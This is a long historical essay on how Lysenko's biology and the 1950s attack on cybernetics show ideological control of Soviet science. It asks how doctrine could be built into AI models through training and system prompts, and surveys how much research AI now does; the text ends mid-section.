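# AI Research Under Political Doctrine and the Lessons of Soviet Science

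## What is ideological control of research, and where does AI come in?

In the twentieth century several governments required their scientists to agree with a political doctrine. The Soviet Union is the best-studied case. From the late 1930s until 1964 its leaders backed a theory of heredity that the agronomist Trofim Lysenko promoted and most biologists elsewhere rejected. Geneticists who opposed it lost their posts, and some lost their lives. In 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics, the study of control, feedback and communication in machines, organisms and societies. Soviet philosophers and journalists denounced it in the early 1950s, but ten years later the Communist Party was promoting it.

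AI systems now do a fair amount of scientific work, and governments can require the companies that build these systems to train them on the official view. Suppose AI produced much of a country's science and deferred to doctrine while doing so. What would go wrong, and how would anyone there find out? The Soviet record is an imperfect guide, because Soviet doctrine bound people, who could say one thing in public, believe another and wait for the leadership to change. Researchers have started testing whether a trained model keeps anything like these private beliefs.

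A doctrine is a set of claims that a ruling authority requires people or machines to affirm, or at least not to contradict. Much of any doctrine concerns values, such as who ought to govern, which no measurement could refute. Doctrine conflicts with science when it includes a protected claim, which is a claim about the world that nobody may publicly contradict, whatever the evidence. In 1934 Stalin told a party congress that the Soviet population had reached 168 million. The census of January 1937 counted about 162 million, and much of the gap came from a famine that officials did not acknowledge. That year the government annulled the census and police arrested the statisticians in charge of it.

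Ideological control is the use of appointments, money, publication, teaching or punishment to make research agree with doctrine. Arrests are its most visible form but probably not its most common. Soviet officials withheld awkward statistics, or never collected them, far more often than they made up false ones. They published very few figures of any kind between 1936 and 1956.

A protected claim can be true. For example, German criminal law makes it an offence to deny the Holocaust, for which the evidence is overwhelming. But a protected claim stands whatever the evidence, so if it is false, nobody can establish this in public. The harm then depends on how much else relies on the claim. A false population figure misleads planners, while a false theory of heredity misleads plant breeders, doctors and everyone they teach.

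A fair test for ideological control is what happens to a researcher who reaches an unwelcome answer. By this test, much that resembles ideological control is something else. A government that funds fusion reactors and neglects the classification of beetles hasn't decided what is true about beetles, and an amateur who finds a new species can still publish it. Ethical rules against experimenting on people without their consent do close off some knowledge, but they restrict only methods, so researchers can still reach any conclusion that permitted methods support. Ordinary bias is common throughout science. Researchers funded by a drug company tend to find that its drug works, and whole fields share blind spots. But no office enforces these errors, and a rival can make a career by exposing them. An AI model that repeats a popular mistake because it was common in its training text is biased in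 this ordinary sense.

Ideological control has no clear boundary, because funding can also be used to control research. In 1996 the US Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, from using injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control", and for two decades the agency funded very little research on firearms. Congress did not shield any claim about guns from challenge, and researchers with other funding kept publishing. But an agency that fears for its budget may avoid a subject entirely, which can look much like a ban from the outside.

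### The Soviet setting

Almost every Soviet scientist worked for the state, so a scientist who lost official favour had no private university or foundation to turn to. The Communist Party, the only legal party, directed the state. Its Central Committee formally governed the party between congresses, and the committee's permanent staff in Moscow vetted appointments to senior scientific posts. The Politburo, a much smaller group at the top of the party, decided large matters, and in Stalin's time Stalin decided them.

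Two academies are important here. The Academy of Sciences, which Peter the Great founded in 1724, ran the leading institutes in physics, chemistry and biology and elected its own members by secret ballot. Agriculture had a separate body, the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences, known by its Russian initials as VASKhNIL. The government set it up in 1929 with the geneticist and plant collector Nikolai Vavilov as its first president. Its institutes bred crops and advised farms, so its leader could influence both agricultural science and the food supply.

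The official Soviet philosophy was dialectical materialism, which holds that the world consists of matter that exists independently of any mind and develops through conflicts between opposing tendencies within it. Party philosophers applied it to nature as well as society, so they could condemn a scientific theory as "idealist" (putting mind before matter) or "mechanistic" (treating living things or societies as mere machines).

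| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1929 | Stalin begins the forced collectivisation of farms. Under party pressure the Academy of Sciences elects its first Communists. The government founds VASKhNIL. |
| 1936 | The Central Committee bans pedology, a study of child development that relied heavily on tests. |
| 1938 | Lysenko becomes president of VASKhNIL. |
| 1940 | Police arrest Vavilov, who dies in prison in 1943. |
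| 1948 | A VASKhNIL session in August condemns genetics, with Stalin's approval. Wiener publishes *Cybernetics*. |
| 1950 | A joint session of the Academy of Sciences and its medical counterpart imposes an official version of Ivan Pavlov's physiology. |
| 1953 | Stalin dies. |
| 1954 | A standard philosophical dictionary condemns cybernetics; the editors drop the entry a year later. |
| 1958 | Wiener's book appears in Russian. |
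| 1961 | The party's new programme calls for the wide use of cybernetics. |
| 1964 | Party leaders remove Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor and Lysenko's last powerful patron. |
| 1965 | Lysenko loses the directorship of the Academy's Institute of Genetics. |

### How developers make a model, and where doctrine can enter

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large mathematical function. It takes text and gives a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The probabilities depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. A model has billions or more of them, and developers set them in stages.

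Pre-training comes first and uses the most text, often trillions of words from web pages, books and computer code. The model predicts the next fragment of text, and a program computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one in two and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers can introduce doctrine at this stage by removing pages that contradict a protected claim or adding a great many that affirm it.

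The pre-trained model will continue any text in any manner, which makes it a poor assistant. Developers then shape its behaviour through fine-tuning, which uses far less data. They first train it on good answers that people have written. Next, they have it produce several answers to one question, raters choose between them, and the developers use these choices to train a second model to score answers. If two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(*a*−*b*)), and training adjusts the scores so that these chances match the raters' choices. The developers then train the main model to give answers that score highly. If raters always prefer the answer that affirms a protected claim, the gap between the scores widens and the main model learns to give that answer.

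In a common variant, an AI model replaces the human raters and follows a written list of principles, so control takes much less labor. A censor's office has to hire, instruct and watch its censors, some of whom will be lazy or privately sympathetic to the author. With an AI rater, adding one sentence to the list of principles can influence millions of ratings.

Some of the later training doesn't depend on people's preferences, because developers also train models to solve mathematics problems with known answers and to write programs that pass automatic tests. Doctrine has little influence on this training unless someone writes it into the answers or tests.

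The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model's operator places ahead of every conversation. It requires no training, and the operator can change it in minutes. The operator can also add filters that delete drafted answers, or connect the model to a search engine that returns only approved pages. Anyone who obtains the model and runs it on their own computers avoids these controls, but the effects of pre-training and fine-tuning remain in the model's parameters.

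A doctrine-trained model is one whose training or standing instructions make it defer to doctrine on some questions. On those questions, it may affirm the protected claim, refuse (openly decline to answer), or deflect (answer evasively without any sign that something is missing). Refusal does the least harm to a scientist relying on the model, because the scientist knows to look elsewhere.

The knowledge a model retains should depend on the stage of development at which developers apply doctrine. If they remove a fact from the pre-training text thoroughly enough, the model never acquires it. If they leave the text alone and penalise the model in fine-tuning for stating the fact, the result may be suppressed knowledge, which the model can state correctly in some conditions but denies or withholds in others because of its training. Suppressed knowledge can in principle be recovered.

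### How much research AI does now

This matters for science because by autumn 2026 AI was doing considerably more than polishing prose, though how much more is hard to determine.

The most detailed company figures are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, which describes how the maker of ChatGPT uses AI agents in its own research. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task of many steps by itself, for example by writing and running analysis code. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For assignments of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with a rate of 79% for watching over training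 runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise may not reflect ability alone. The 46% is a share of the tasks people chose to delegate, not of all the company's research.

Mathematics has the best public data, because many authors now state whether they used AI. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) used a model to extract these statements from all 32,944 mathematics preprints (papers posted online before journal review) from 1 March to 20 August. Disclosed use of AI rose from 4.75% of papers in March to 24.14% in August. Substantive use, such as constructing a proof or checking one formally, rose from 1.39% to 14.09%, and roughly doubled between July and August. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, by Abrishami for the research group Epoch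 AI, found nearly the same total for August, but only 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution. Because the two estimates of substantive use differ by more than a factor of two, they should carry less weight than the totals.

The share looked higher still a month later. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, checked by hand all 152 new papers in classical analysis and representation theory from 14 to 18 September and found that 35% reported using AI for the mathematics itself. Jin and colleagues had found an average of about 7% in the same two fields from March to August. Fast growth could explain much of the difference, but De Bie also included papers cross-listed from other fields and may have read the statements more generously. More awkwardly, 56% of the papers had no statement at all, and only 4% reported using no AI.

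AI has also contributed to larger results. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis is a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge worked with Anthropic's model Claude, and along with the announcement he published a 17-million-line version of the proof that a computer can check.

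Outside mathematics the figures are lower or harder to interpret. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) reports that 11% of economics working papers disclosed AI use in the first half of 2026, and 21% from July to October. In computer science, *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports disclosure in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. But 95 of those submissions carried an identical statement that AI was used only to improve the language. A count of disclosures therefore combines authors who used AI to fix their grammar with authors who used it to find a proof, and it misses those who used AI without disclosing it.

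People still choose most of the questions. Jin and colleagues found substantive AI use in 1,712 mathematics papers. AI helped construct proofs in 1,225 of them and formulate the problem in only 146. Open-ended research, where nobody can say in advance what success looks like, seems to be the hardest part to hand over. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of computing and six days to work. The original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, and when their own automated reviews pointed out problems, they added caveats and carried on. Both stopped with more than half of one budget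 unspent.

The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. Kirgis and colleagues call the findings tentative and plan to repeat the exercise with newer models, which may well do better. They disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lack creativity, while others think they commit to an early conclusion and cannot use criticism.

AI also depends on people for most new observations. An agent can analyse ten years of harvest records in minutes, but farm workers have to grow and weigh the crop, and an official decides which farms report. In agronomy, medicine and economics, agents rely on records from farms, hospitals and statistical offices, so ideological control can affect the data before they reach any model.

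## How did Lysenko's biology become Soviet doctrine?

In the 1920s the Soviet Union was one of the best places to study heredity. The American geneticist Hermann Muller brought stocks of fruit flies to Moscow in 1922, and Soviet biologists were soon doing original work on how genes vary in wild populations. Vavilov travelled to about 50 countries to collect seeds of crops and their wild relatives for breeders to cross with Soviet varieties. When the British geneticist William Bateson visited him in 1925, Vavilov was running 400 research stations with about 20,000 workers, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*.

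The government paid for all this because it expected better harvests. But a breeder who crosses two wheats has to grow and select the offspring for years before farmers can plant a new variety. At the end of the decade Stalin forced the peasants into collective farms, food ran short, and officials wanted results within a season or two.

### An order before the trials

Winter wheat needs weeks of cold before it will flower, so farmers sow it in autumn, and a harsh winter can kill it. In 1928 Lysenko, a Ukrainian peasant's son working at a plant-breeding station in Azerbaijan, published a method, known in English as vernalization, that avoids this risk. The farmer moistens winter seed until it begins to sprout, keeps it cold for some weeks and sows it in spring. The plants then ripen the same summer.

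The effect is real, and others, including the German botanist Gustav Gassner, had described it before Lysenko. None of them had found that it raised yields. Still, a region whose winter wheat had frozen might get a crop, and not everyone thought Lysenko was a fraud. *Why dogma into science won't go*, a Times Higher Education review of the historian Nils Roll-Hansen's book on the affair, quotes an early visitor who thought him "fearless and undoubtedly talented", but also uneducated and extremely egotistical.

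In November 1929 four leading plant specialists called vernalization promising but advised thorough testing before farms adopted it. The authorities ordered its immediate use in 1931, as Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky recount in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (2019). From then on, Lysenko's main evidence came from questionnaires filled in by farm managers, who had good reason to report that a technique the government favoured had worked.

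Lysenko also promised new crop varieties in two to three years, while geneticists promised them in four to five, which was already optimistic. He soon reported success. After the famine of 1932–33, the commissar for agriculture told Vavilov to help Lysenko in every way, and Vavilov did so in good faith.

By 1935, farms had used vernalization long enough to judge it. Workers had to wet, chill and turn large heaps of grain by hand. The treated seed often germinated badly, and Lysenko blamed enemies for the poor results.

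### What Lysenko claimed about heredity

Geneticists by then agreed that heredity resides mainly in genes, which lie along the chromosomes, threadlike structures in the nucleus of the cell. A pea plant has two copies of each gene and passes one of them, at random, to each seed. Nothing that happens to the plant's body during its life rewrites those genes to suit. The German biologist August Weismann had laid the ground for this view in the 1880s, when he argued that the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm are separate from the rest of the body. (The separation is looser in plants, which form these cells late, from ordinary growing shoots.)

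Lysenko held that heredity belongs to every particle of a living body and depends on its metabolism. He argued that people could change what an organism passes on, in a direction they chose, by changing the conditions in which it grows. In *Soviet Biology* (Lysenko, 1950), the English edition of his 1948 report, he called the inheritance of acquired characters "possible and necessary". He denied that chromosomes have any special role in heredity, but not, as popular accounts sometimes claim, that they exist or transmit heredity in sexual reproduction.

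In *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science*, Lysenko (1948) described his showpiece, a tomato graft, to an audience of biologists and farm officials. He had grafted a shoot from a variety with cut leaves and yellowish fruit onto a rooted plant with uncut, potato-like leaves and red fruit, then sown seed from the rooted plant's fruit. Most of the offspring looked like their parent, but six had cut leaves, and several of these bore yellow fruit. Lysenko concluded that heredity had passed through the sap. The botanist Petr Zhukovskii suspected stray pollen. Lysenko replied, correctly, that a cross between the two varieties would have given red fruit in the first generation. But a few misplaced seeds of the yellow variety would have grown into the plants he showed, and he mentioned no ungrafted plants grown for comparison. Biologists have since found that DNA can move between grafted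 plants, though only among cells near the join.

Lysenko claimed that vernalization changes heredity, so that chilling could permanently turn a winter wheat into a spring wheat. In thale cress, the small weed in which biologists have studied vernalization most closely, cold shuts down a gene that delays flowering, and the gene stays off as the plant's cells divide. But the gene comes back on in the embryos of the next generation, so those plants need a period of cold too.

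*Making Sense of the Lysenko Affair* (Flores, 2021), an essay in a socialist magazine, describes Lysenko's 1937 attempt to convert a winter wheat called Kooperatorka into spring wheat. He used two samples, one of which died, and announced success based on the other. Critics told him that such a result means nothing unless the seed is genetically pure, because an impure batch of winter wheat may already contain some spring wheat.

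Lysenko's theory had a political appeal that didn't depend on the evidence. Genetics described a hereditary substance that passes between generations unaffected by the body. This sounded to party philosophers like an immortal soul, and Lysenko called it "essentially mystical". He also complained that the laws of genetics rest on chance, whereas a planned economy needed certainty. Stalin himself believed that organisms inherit acquired traits. Lysenko named his theory Michurinist biology after Ivan Michurin, a popular fruit breeder who died in 1935. Michurin's method of crossing distantly related varieties had little to do with the theory.

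Whether Lysenko believed any of it is disputed. *A Brief History of Soviet Biology Under Lysenkoism* (2025) argues that he was deceiving people, citing inconsistencies within his articles. Flores gives more weight to resentment and ambition, and reports that late in life Lysenko told the historian Loren Graham that well-born geneticists had no room for a peasant, and said, "I had to fight to be recognized." Either way, he needed officials who would accept his reports without a controlled trial.

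### The purge

In a 1935 speech with Stalin in the audience, Lysenko said that the dispute in biology was a class struggle and that opponents of his work were class enemies. Stalin called out "Bravo". Over the next few years, such an accusation could get a person killed. Isaak Prezent, a philosopher with legal training who had become Lysenko's chief ideologist, helped write many of these accusations.

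In April 1937 Lysenko complained at a meeting of VASKhNIL's leaders that they were giving his work too little support. The police shot the academy's president, Aleksandr Muralov, and two of his deputies soon afterwards. Twelve of its 52 academicians died this way between 1936 and 1938, and Lysenko became president in 1938. The purge also took people who were useful to him, and Flores notes that none of his three mentors survived it, so it would be too simple to say that he had his rivals killed.

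Lysenko's part in Vavilov's fate is better documented. In June 1939 he and Prezent wrote to Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of the government, that Vavilov was making anti-Soviet statements and trying to give the impression that the state was persecuting science. Police arrested Vavilov the next year, and he died of starvation in prison in 1943, while his staff in besieged Leningrad guarded the seed collection from hungry people and rats. At least ten other leading researchers at his plant institute were shot after their arrest or died in prison, twelve more spent years in prison or exile, and over 26 were dismissed.

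Even so, genetics was not yet forbidden. Marxists Internet Archive's *Genetics in the Soviet Union* (1940) reproduces speeches from an October 1939 conference where 53 scientists spoke, and Vavilov and Lysenko publicly opposed each other. Universities continued to teach genetics until 1948. Lysenko had police support against particular people, but a biologist willing to take the risk could still contradict his theory in print.

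### Kolmogorov and the peas

The best rebuttal came from the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who had put probability theory on its modern foundations. Gregor Mendel had found in the 1860s that when a hybrid pea plant pollinates itself, about three quarters of its offspring show the dominant form of a trait and one quarter show the recessive form. In 1939 N. I. Ermolaeva, a member of Lysenko's camp, published a repetition of Mendel's experiments. She found that the proportion varied a good deal from one family of seeds to the next and concluded that no three-to-one law existed. The geneticist Aleksandr Serebrovsky showed her article to Kolmogorov, who answered it in 1940.

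He argued that Mendel's law predicts the variation in results as well as the average. Each seed has a three-in-four chance of showing the dominant trait. Among 100 plants, 75 should show it on average, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the chance error) of √(100 × ¾ × ¼), or about 4.3. A count of 68 is 7 short, or 1.6 standard deviations. Chance alone produces a gap at least that large in about 13% of such experiments, so a count of 68 does not refute the law.

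Ratios vary more in small families, and half of Ermolaeva's families for seed-coat colour had fewer than 12 seeds. In a family of 12, the law predicts 9 with the dominant colour and a standard deviation of 1.5, so a family with only 7 (58%) is ordinary.

Kolmogorov put every family on the same scale. If *m* of a family's *n* seeds are dominant, its normalised deviation is

Δ = (*m*/*n* − ¾) / √(3/(16*n*)).

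If Mendel was right and the families are large enough, Δ should follow the bell curve, so about 68% of families should lie within one standard deviation of the expected share. Kolmogorov counted 67% for flower and seed-coat colour and 69% for seed-leaf colour. Ermolaeva had taken the large number of families outside that range as evidence against Mendel, but about 32% should fall there if he was right, and it would have been suspicious if every family had shown a ratio of exactly three to one.

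Kolmogorov also compared the whole distribution of deviations with the bell curve, using a test he had invented in 1933, and called the data a brilliant new confirmation of Mendel's laws. He overstated the result. In *A.N. Kolmogorov's defence of Mendelism*, Stark and Seneta re-examined Ermolaeva's tables and found that his test was poorly suited to families as small as two seeds, and that he had probably made a mistake in applying it. Some entries must be experimental errors. One supposed hybrid gave ten recessive seeds and no dominant ones, which has a probability of about one in a million. When Stark and Seneta kept only the families with at least 20 seeds, dropped one impossible entry and used a more suitable test, they got probabilities of 0.09 and 0.11. Both are above the usual 0.05 threshold for rejecting a hypothesis, so the data are compatible with Mendel's laws, though they fit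 less closely than Kolmogorov thought.

Lysenko replied that Kolmogorov was wrong and that no single proportion governs the offspring of hybrids. He also forwarded to the same journal a note by the party philosopher Ernst Kolman, who argued that data compatible with a theory do not prove it, since they may also be compatible with other theories. This is true and counts against the word "confirmation", but it doesn't support Ermolaeva's claim of a refutation. Kolmogorov only had to show that she had not refuted the theory, which he did.

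Nobody in authority acted on the argument. Eight years later Vasily Nemchinov, a statistician who headed the country's main agricultural college, told a hostile audience that he could verify the chromosome theory by statistics. His fellow statisticians formally condemned him for it at a conference soon afterwards. *Theory of Probability and Statistics as Exemplified in Short Dictums* (2021), a collection of quotations, includes their resolution, in which they accused him of treating statistics as an "arbiter" over the other sciences, a fair description of how Kolmogorov had used it.

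### August 1948

After the war Lysenko's position weakened. Biologists and plant breeders sent the Central Committee many complaints about him. In 1947 he denied in a popular newspaper that plants of the same species compete with each other, and professors at Moscow State University attacked the idea in print and at two conferences. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, the young chemist in charge of science at the Central Committee, criticised him before party officials.

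Lysenko had already appealed directly to Stalin in a letter of 27 October 1947. He asked for administrative measures against the geneticists and claimed that their science served racism and eugenics (the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children). He also reported on a branching wheat. Stalin had given him 200 grams of its seed the previous year, and Lysenko promised a harvest of 15,000 kilograms per hectare at a time when Soviet wheat usually gave 700 or 800. Earlier attempts to grow branching wheat on farms had failed. Stalin replied four days later that Michurin's theory was the only scientific one in biology and that the party would support Lysenko.

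*Lysenkoism in Biology*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, relates that when Zhdanov criticised Lysenko the next spring, Lysenko complained to Stalin and offered to resign as head of the agricultural academy. Zhdanov had to apologise. In July Stalin corrected the text of Lysenko's coming report and explained his changes to him. The Soviet biologist and dissident Zhores Medvedev, in Marxistarkiv's *Stalin och Lysenko*, adds that Stalin told Lysenko to announce that the Central Committee had read and approved the report, although it had not. Flores treats the approval as real. If Medvedev is right, Stalin's own approval was presented as that of a committee that had never discussed the report.

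The academy met in Moscow from 31 July to 7 August, with about 700 people present. Lysenko's report took up the first day, and on the second the delegates went to see the branching wheat. Then 56 speakers responded. Eight defended genetics, most of them cautiously. Zhukovskii offered to accept Lysenko's methods if they worked in practice. The physiologist Boris Zavadovskii pointed out that millions of hectares already grew wheat and rye that geneticists had bred. Iosif Rapoport, who had discovered chemicals that cause mutations, was blunter and told the meeting, correctly, that biologists were close to finding out what genes are made of. James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA five years later.

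Lysenko had a reasonable answer to Zavadovskii. He said that breeders had selected several of those famous wheats from the mixed varieties peasants already grew, using a method older than Mendelian genetics. But he weakened his case by claiming that American farming had no use for genetics either. By 1948 most American maize was hybrid, produced by crossing inbred lines, a method that came directly out of genetics.

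None of this affected the outcome. Lysenko began his closing speech by saying that someone had asked what the Central Committee thought of his report. "The Central Committee of the Party has examined my report and approved it," he said, and the audience stood and applauded. At the last sitting, three of the eight, including Zhukovskii, took back what they had said, as the verbatim record in VASKhNIL's *О положении в биологической науке* (1948) shows. Four more did so later. Rapoport refused, and the party expelled him. He could not return to research for about ten years.

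That speech turned Lysenko's biology from a favoured theory into a protected claim. Within three weeks, the USSR Academy of Sciences issued a decree, *Michurinist Biology* (1948), that removed the head of its biology division and closed its cytogenetics laboratory, which studied chromosomes. The minister of higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively fought the Michurinists. Universities dismissed 127 teachers that autumn alone, including 66 professors, and several thousand people eventually lost a job, a rank or a leading post. Officials pulped textbooks and had laboratories destroy their mutant stocks. When the probability theorist Sergei Bernstein refused to cut a few pages on Mendel from the new edition of his textbook, the publisher stopped it in proof.

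The Academy's president was Sergei Vavilov, a physicist and the brother of Nikolai Vavilov, who had starved in prison. In public he promised to eliminate "reactionary-idealistic biology", but in his diary he wrote, "Everything is so sad and shameful." Because he complied, the Academy kept the right to conduct its own purge, and Borinskaya and colleagues think this is why it lost fewer people than the universities did.

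### Breeding by one method and crediting another

Many people who had to produce working crops kept using genetics but stopped mentioning it. At the August session Pavel Lukyanenko, who had trained under Nikolai Vavilov, presented a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease. He had bred it by genetic methods but credited Michurinist biology. Borinskaya and colleagues read his speech as a sign that leading breeders generally relied on Vavilov's work while pretending to follow Lysenko. Lukyanenko's later wheat Bezostaya 1, which had an Argentine variety in its ancestry, became one of the most widely grown in the world.

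On the farms, too, local officials kept praising vernalization through the 1940s while they quietly dropped it and went back to methods that worked, according to Flores. In Hungary, the government imported Michurinist biology wholesale, but a Genetic Institute continued its plant research with a geneticist as director. Szabó (2014), in *The presence and perception of Lysenkoism and Michurinist biology*, examined the institute's archives to see how far the official theory had affected it, starting from the observation that it had apparently resisted the campaign from 1948 to 1965.

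Crediting their work to Lysenko let geneticists save a good deal of practical breeding, but it probably also made the doctrine last longer. Every wheat variety they credited to him counted as another success for his theory. An honest official in Moscow who checked the theory against its published results would have found good varieties with Michurin's name attached, and could not have told which breeders had credited him sincerely.

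### The end of Lysenko's power

Stalin was losing patience with Lysenko by the early 1950s. In 1952 he allowed a botanical journal to publish an attack on Lysenko's account of how species arise. After Stalin died, Lysenko made new promises to Khrushchev, who liked him and shared his taste for quick solutions.

In October 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter to the Central Committee's leadership demanding an end to Lysenko's domination of biology. Three biologists drafted it and collected the signatures. Many of the signers were physicists and mathematicians, including Lev Landau, Igor Tamm and leading figures of the nuclear and rocket programmes, whom the state could not easily punish because it needed their work. Khrushchev reportedly called the letter outrageous, but Lysenko gave up the presidency of VASKhNIL in 1956. Genetics revived where he had no authority, in laboratories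 inside physics institutes and later under the heading of cybernetics. In 1963 Mikhail Lobashev in Leningrad published the first genetics textbook since the ban.

Lysenko still advised Khrushchev, and criticising Lysenko was still unwise. In June 1964, after Tamm and the physicist Andrei Sakharov spoke against one of Lysenko's allies, the Academy's members voted by secret ballot not to admit him. The Central Committee removed Khrushchev that October, and Lysenko lost his institute within months.

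In early 1965 a commission from the Academy also inspected his experimental farm near Moscow, which the press had praised for years as a model. Lysenko had crossed dairy cows with bulls of the Jersey breed, which gives very rich milk, and fed the pregnant cows heavily. He claimed that later generations would keep giving rich milk however little Jersey ancestry they had. The commission found from the farm's own records that the milk's fat content fell as Jersey ancestry decreased, much as ordinary genetics predicts. It also found that the farm had received far more feed, fertiliser and machinery than its neighbours. Soviet scientists could have carried out this ordinary audit ten years earlier if they had been given access.

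Lysenko's followers kept many of their posts. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the August session, was president of VASKhNIL from 1965 to 1978. Historians could not write freely about the affair until the mid-1980s.

### How much harm did it do?

The dates of the Soviet famines don't support the popular claim that Lysenko starved millions of people. Alan Finkel, then Australia's chief scientist, made a milder claim in a 2017 speech quoted by The Conversation: "Western crops flourished. Russian crops failed." The worst famine, in 1932–33, killed about six million people, mainly because the state forced collectivisation and seized grain from people who had little else to eat. Lysenko was then a rising agronomist in Odessa with no power over farm policy, and in 1932 farms sowed vernalized seed on only some tens of thousands of hectares, out of roughly 100 million under grain. Another famine killed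 about two million after the war, when he had run VASKhNIL for eight years, but drought, war damage and the state's grain policy explain most of it.

Famine contributed more to Lysenko's rise than his biology contributed to famine. Each famine made the leadership more willing to believe in a quick remedy and more eager to find someone to blame, and Lysenko offered both. The first famine brought him the commissar's backing, and the second helped him win Stalin's in 1947.

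Lysenko damaged farming, though nobody has a good estimate of how much. Vernalization wasted seed and labour. He also planned to plant forest belts across the steppe in dense clusters, on the theory that young trees of one species help each other, and the plan failed badly. Soviet grain yields stayed well below those of Western Europe and North America, but climate, poor management and shortages of fertiliser would have kept them low under any theory of heredity.

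China's new Communist government adopted Michurinist biology from the Soviet Union. It officially rehabilitated genetics in 1956 but soon resumed persecuting geneticists, along with other scientists. In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise rapidly. His officials pressed farmers to sow grain far more densely than usual, following Lysenko's claim that plants of the same species do not compete. In fact, they compete hardest with each other, because they need the same light, water and nutrients at the same time. Yield per hectare rises with density up to a point, then falls as the crowded plants shade and starve one another.

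China's famine of 1959–61 killed at least 15 million people and perhaps 30 to 40 million. *Stamping Out Science, 1948* says it is widely acknowledged that Lysenko's ideas contributed, which seems right. But the state also took grain on the basis of inflated harvest reports and moved farm workers into steelmaking, and these policies probably killed more people than close planting did. It is therefore a mistake to attribute the whole death toll to Lysenko.

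The damage to science is easier to see than the damage to harvests. A generation of Soviet students learned no genetics while biologists elsewhere were working out the structure of DNA and how cells read it. Serebrovsky, who had brought Ermolaeva's article to Kolmogorov, had proposed controlling insect pests by releasing insects with rearranged chromosomes, which would produce few surviving young when they mated. *Lysenko and the Screwworm Fly* describes how Soviet authorities disregarded the idea. From the 1950s, American entomologists used a method that works on a similar principle, releasing enormous numbers of sterilised flies to drive out the screwworm, whose maggots eat living cattle.

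## Why was cybernetics condemned and then embraced?

Cybernetics fell into disgrace between 1950 and 1954 through a series of newspaper and journal articles, and historians still disagree about whether anyone ordered them. There was no public announcement like Lysenko's speech, which drew a standing ovation and marked the day his opponents' science became forbidden.

During the war Wiener had worked on aiming guns at aircraft. A gunner has to aim where the aircraft will be and adjust after each miss. Engineers call this kind of correction feedback. A device measures the gap between its current state and its target state, then acts to shrink the gap, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Wiener argued that a hand reaching for a pencil works the same way, and that both animals and machines steer themselves by passing messages. He and the American engineer Claude Shannon had worked out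 how to measure such messages. A message of probability *p* carries −log *p* units of information, whether it travels along a wire or a nerve. The same quantity is the penalty in a language model's training. Engineers found this measure useful, but it was hard to reconcile with a philosophy in which everything that exists is matter.

### A campaign without a clear order

After NATO was founded in 1949, the party's propaganda department told the press to attack America harder, and editors had quotas to fill. The historian Slava Gerovitch describes one result in Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015). In January 1950, the cover of *Time* magazine showed an early computer, the Harvard Mark III, in military uniform, with the question "Can Man Build a Superman?" In May, Boris Agapov, science editor of the literary newspaper *Literaturnaya gazeta*, based an article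 on it, mocking the capitalists' "sweet dream" of replacing workers and soldiers with robots. He had not read Wiener's book. Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, quotes his description of Wiener as unknown except for being old, "very fleshy" and a cigar smoker.

Nobody had commissioned Agapov's article, and it never used the word "cybernetics". But he had won two Stalin Prizes for film scripts, and his attack in that newspaper looked like a signal from above. Libraries withdrew Wiener's book, and only secret military collections seem to have kept it, so most people could no longer check what critics said about Wiener.

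The psychologist Mikhail Yaroshevsky wrote the next attacks, in a 1951 essay collection and then in *Literaturnaya gazeta*. Because he relied on Agapov and an American journal of semantics, the study of meaning, he mistook cybernetics for a branch of semantics. Wiener had warned that computers were "bound to devalue the human brain", as factory machines had devalued the arm, and he wanted a society that valued more than buying and selling. Yaroshevsky treated the warning as a proposal, writing that "semanticists-cannibals" had concluded from it that most of humanity must be exterminated.

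Other critics attacked Wiener's remark that information is neither matter nor energy, calling it a road to religion. They also complained that he reduced the brain to a machine. In the terms of dialectical materialism, they were accusing him of both idealism and mechanism, which are opposite errors.

The best-informed attack, *Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?*, appeared in October 1953 in *Voprosy filosofii*, the leading philosophical journal, signed "Materialist." The author made some reasonable points. He cited the French physicist Louis de Broglie, who thought that nobody could credit a computer with a consciousness like ours, and a Harvard professor who equated the most complex machine of the day with a flatworm's nervous system. But he also claimed that cyberneticists wanted to replace troublesome people with machines. He praised the computers themselves, writing that they never made mistakes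 and would help to design bridges and tall buildings, but complained that the Americans used theirs mainly for war.

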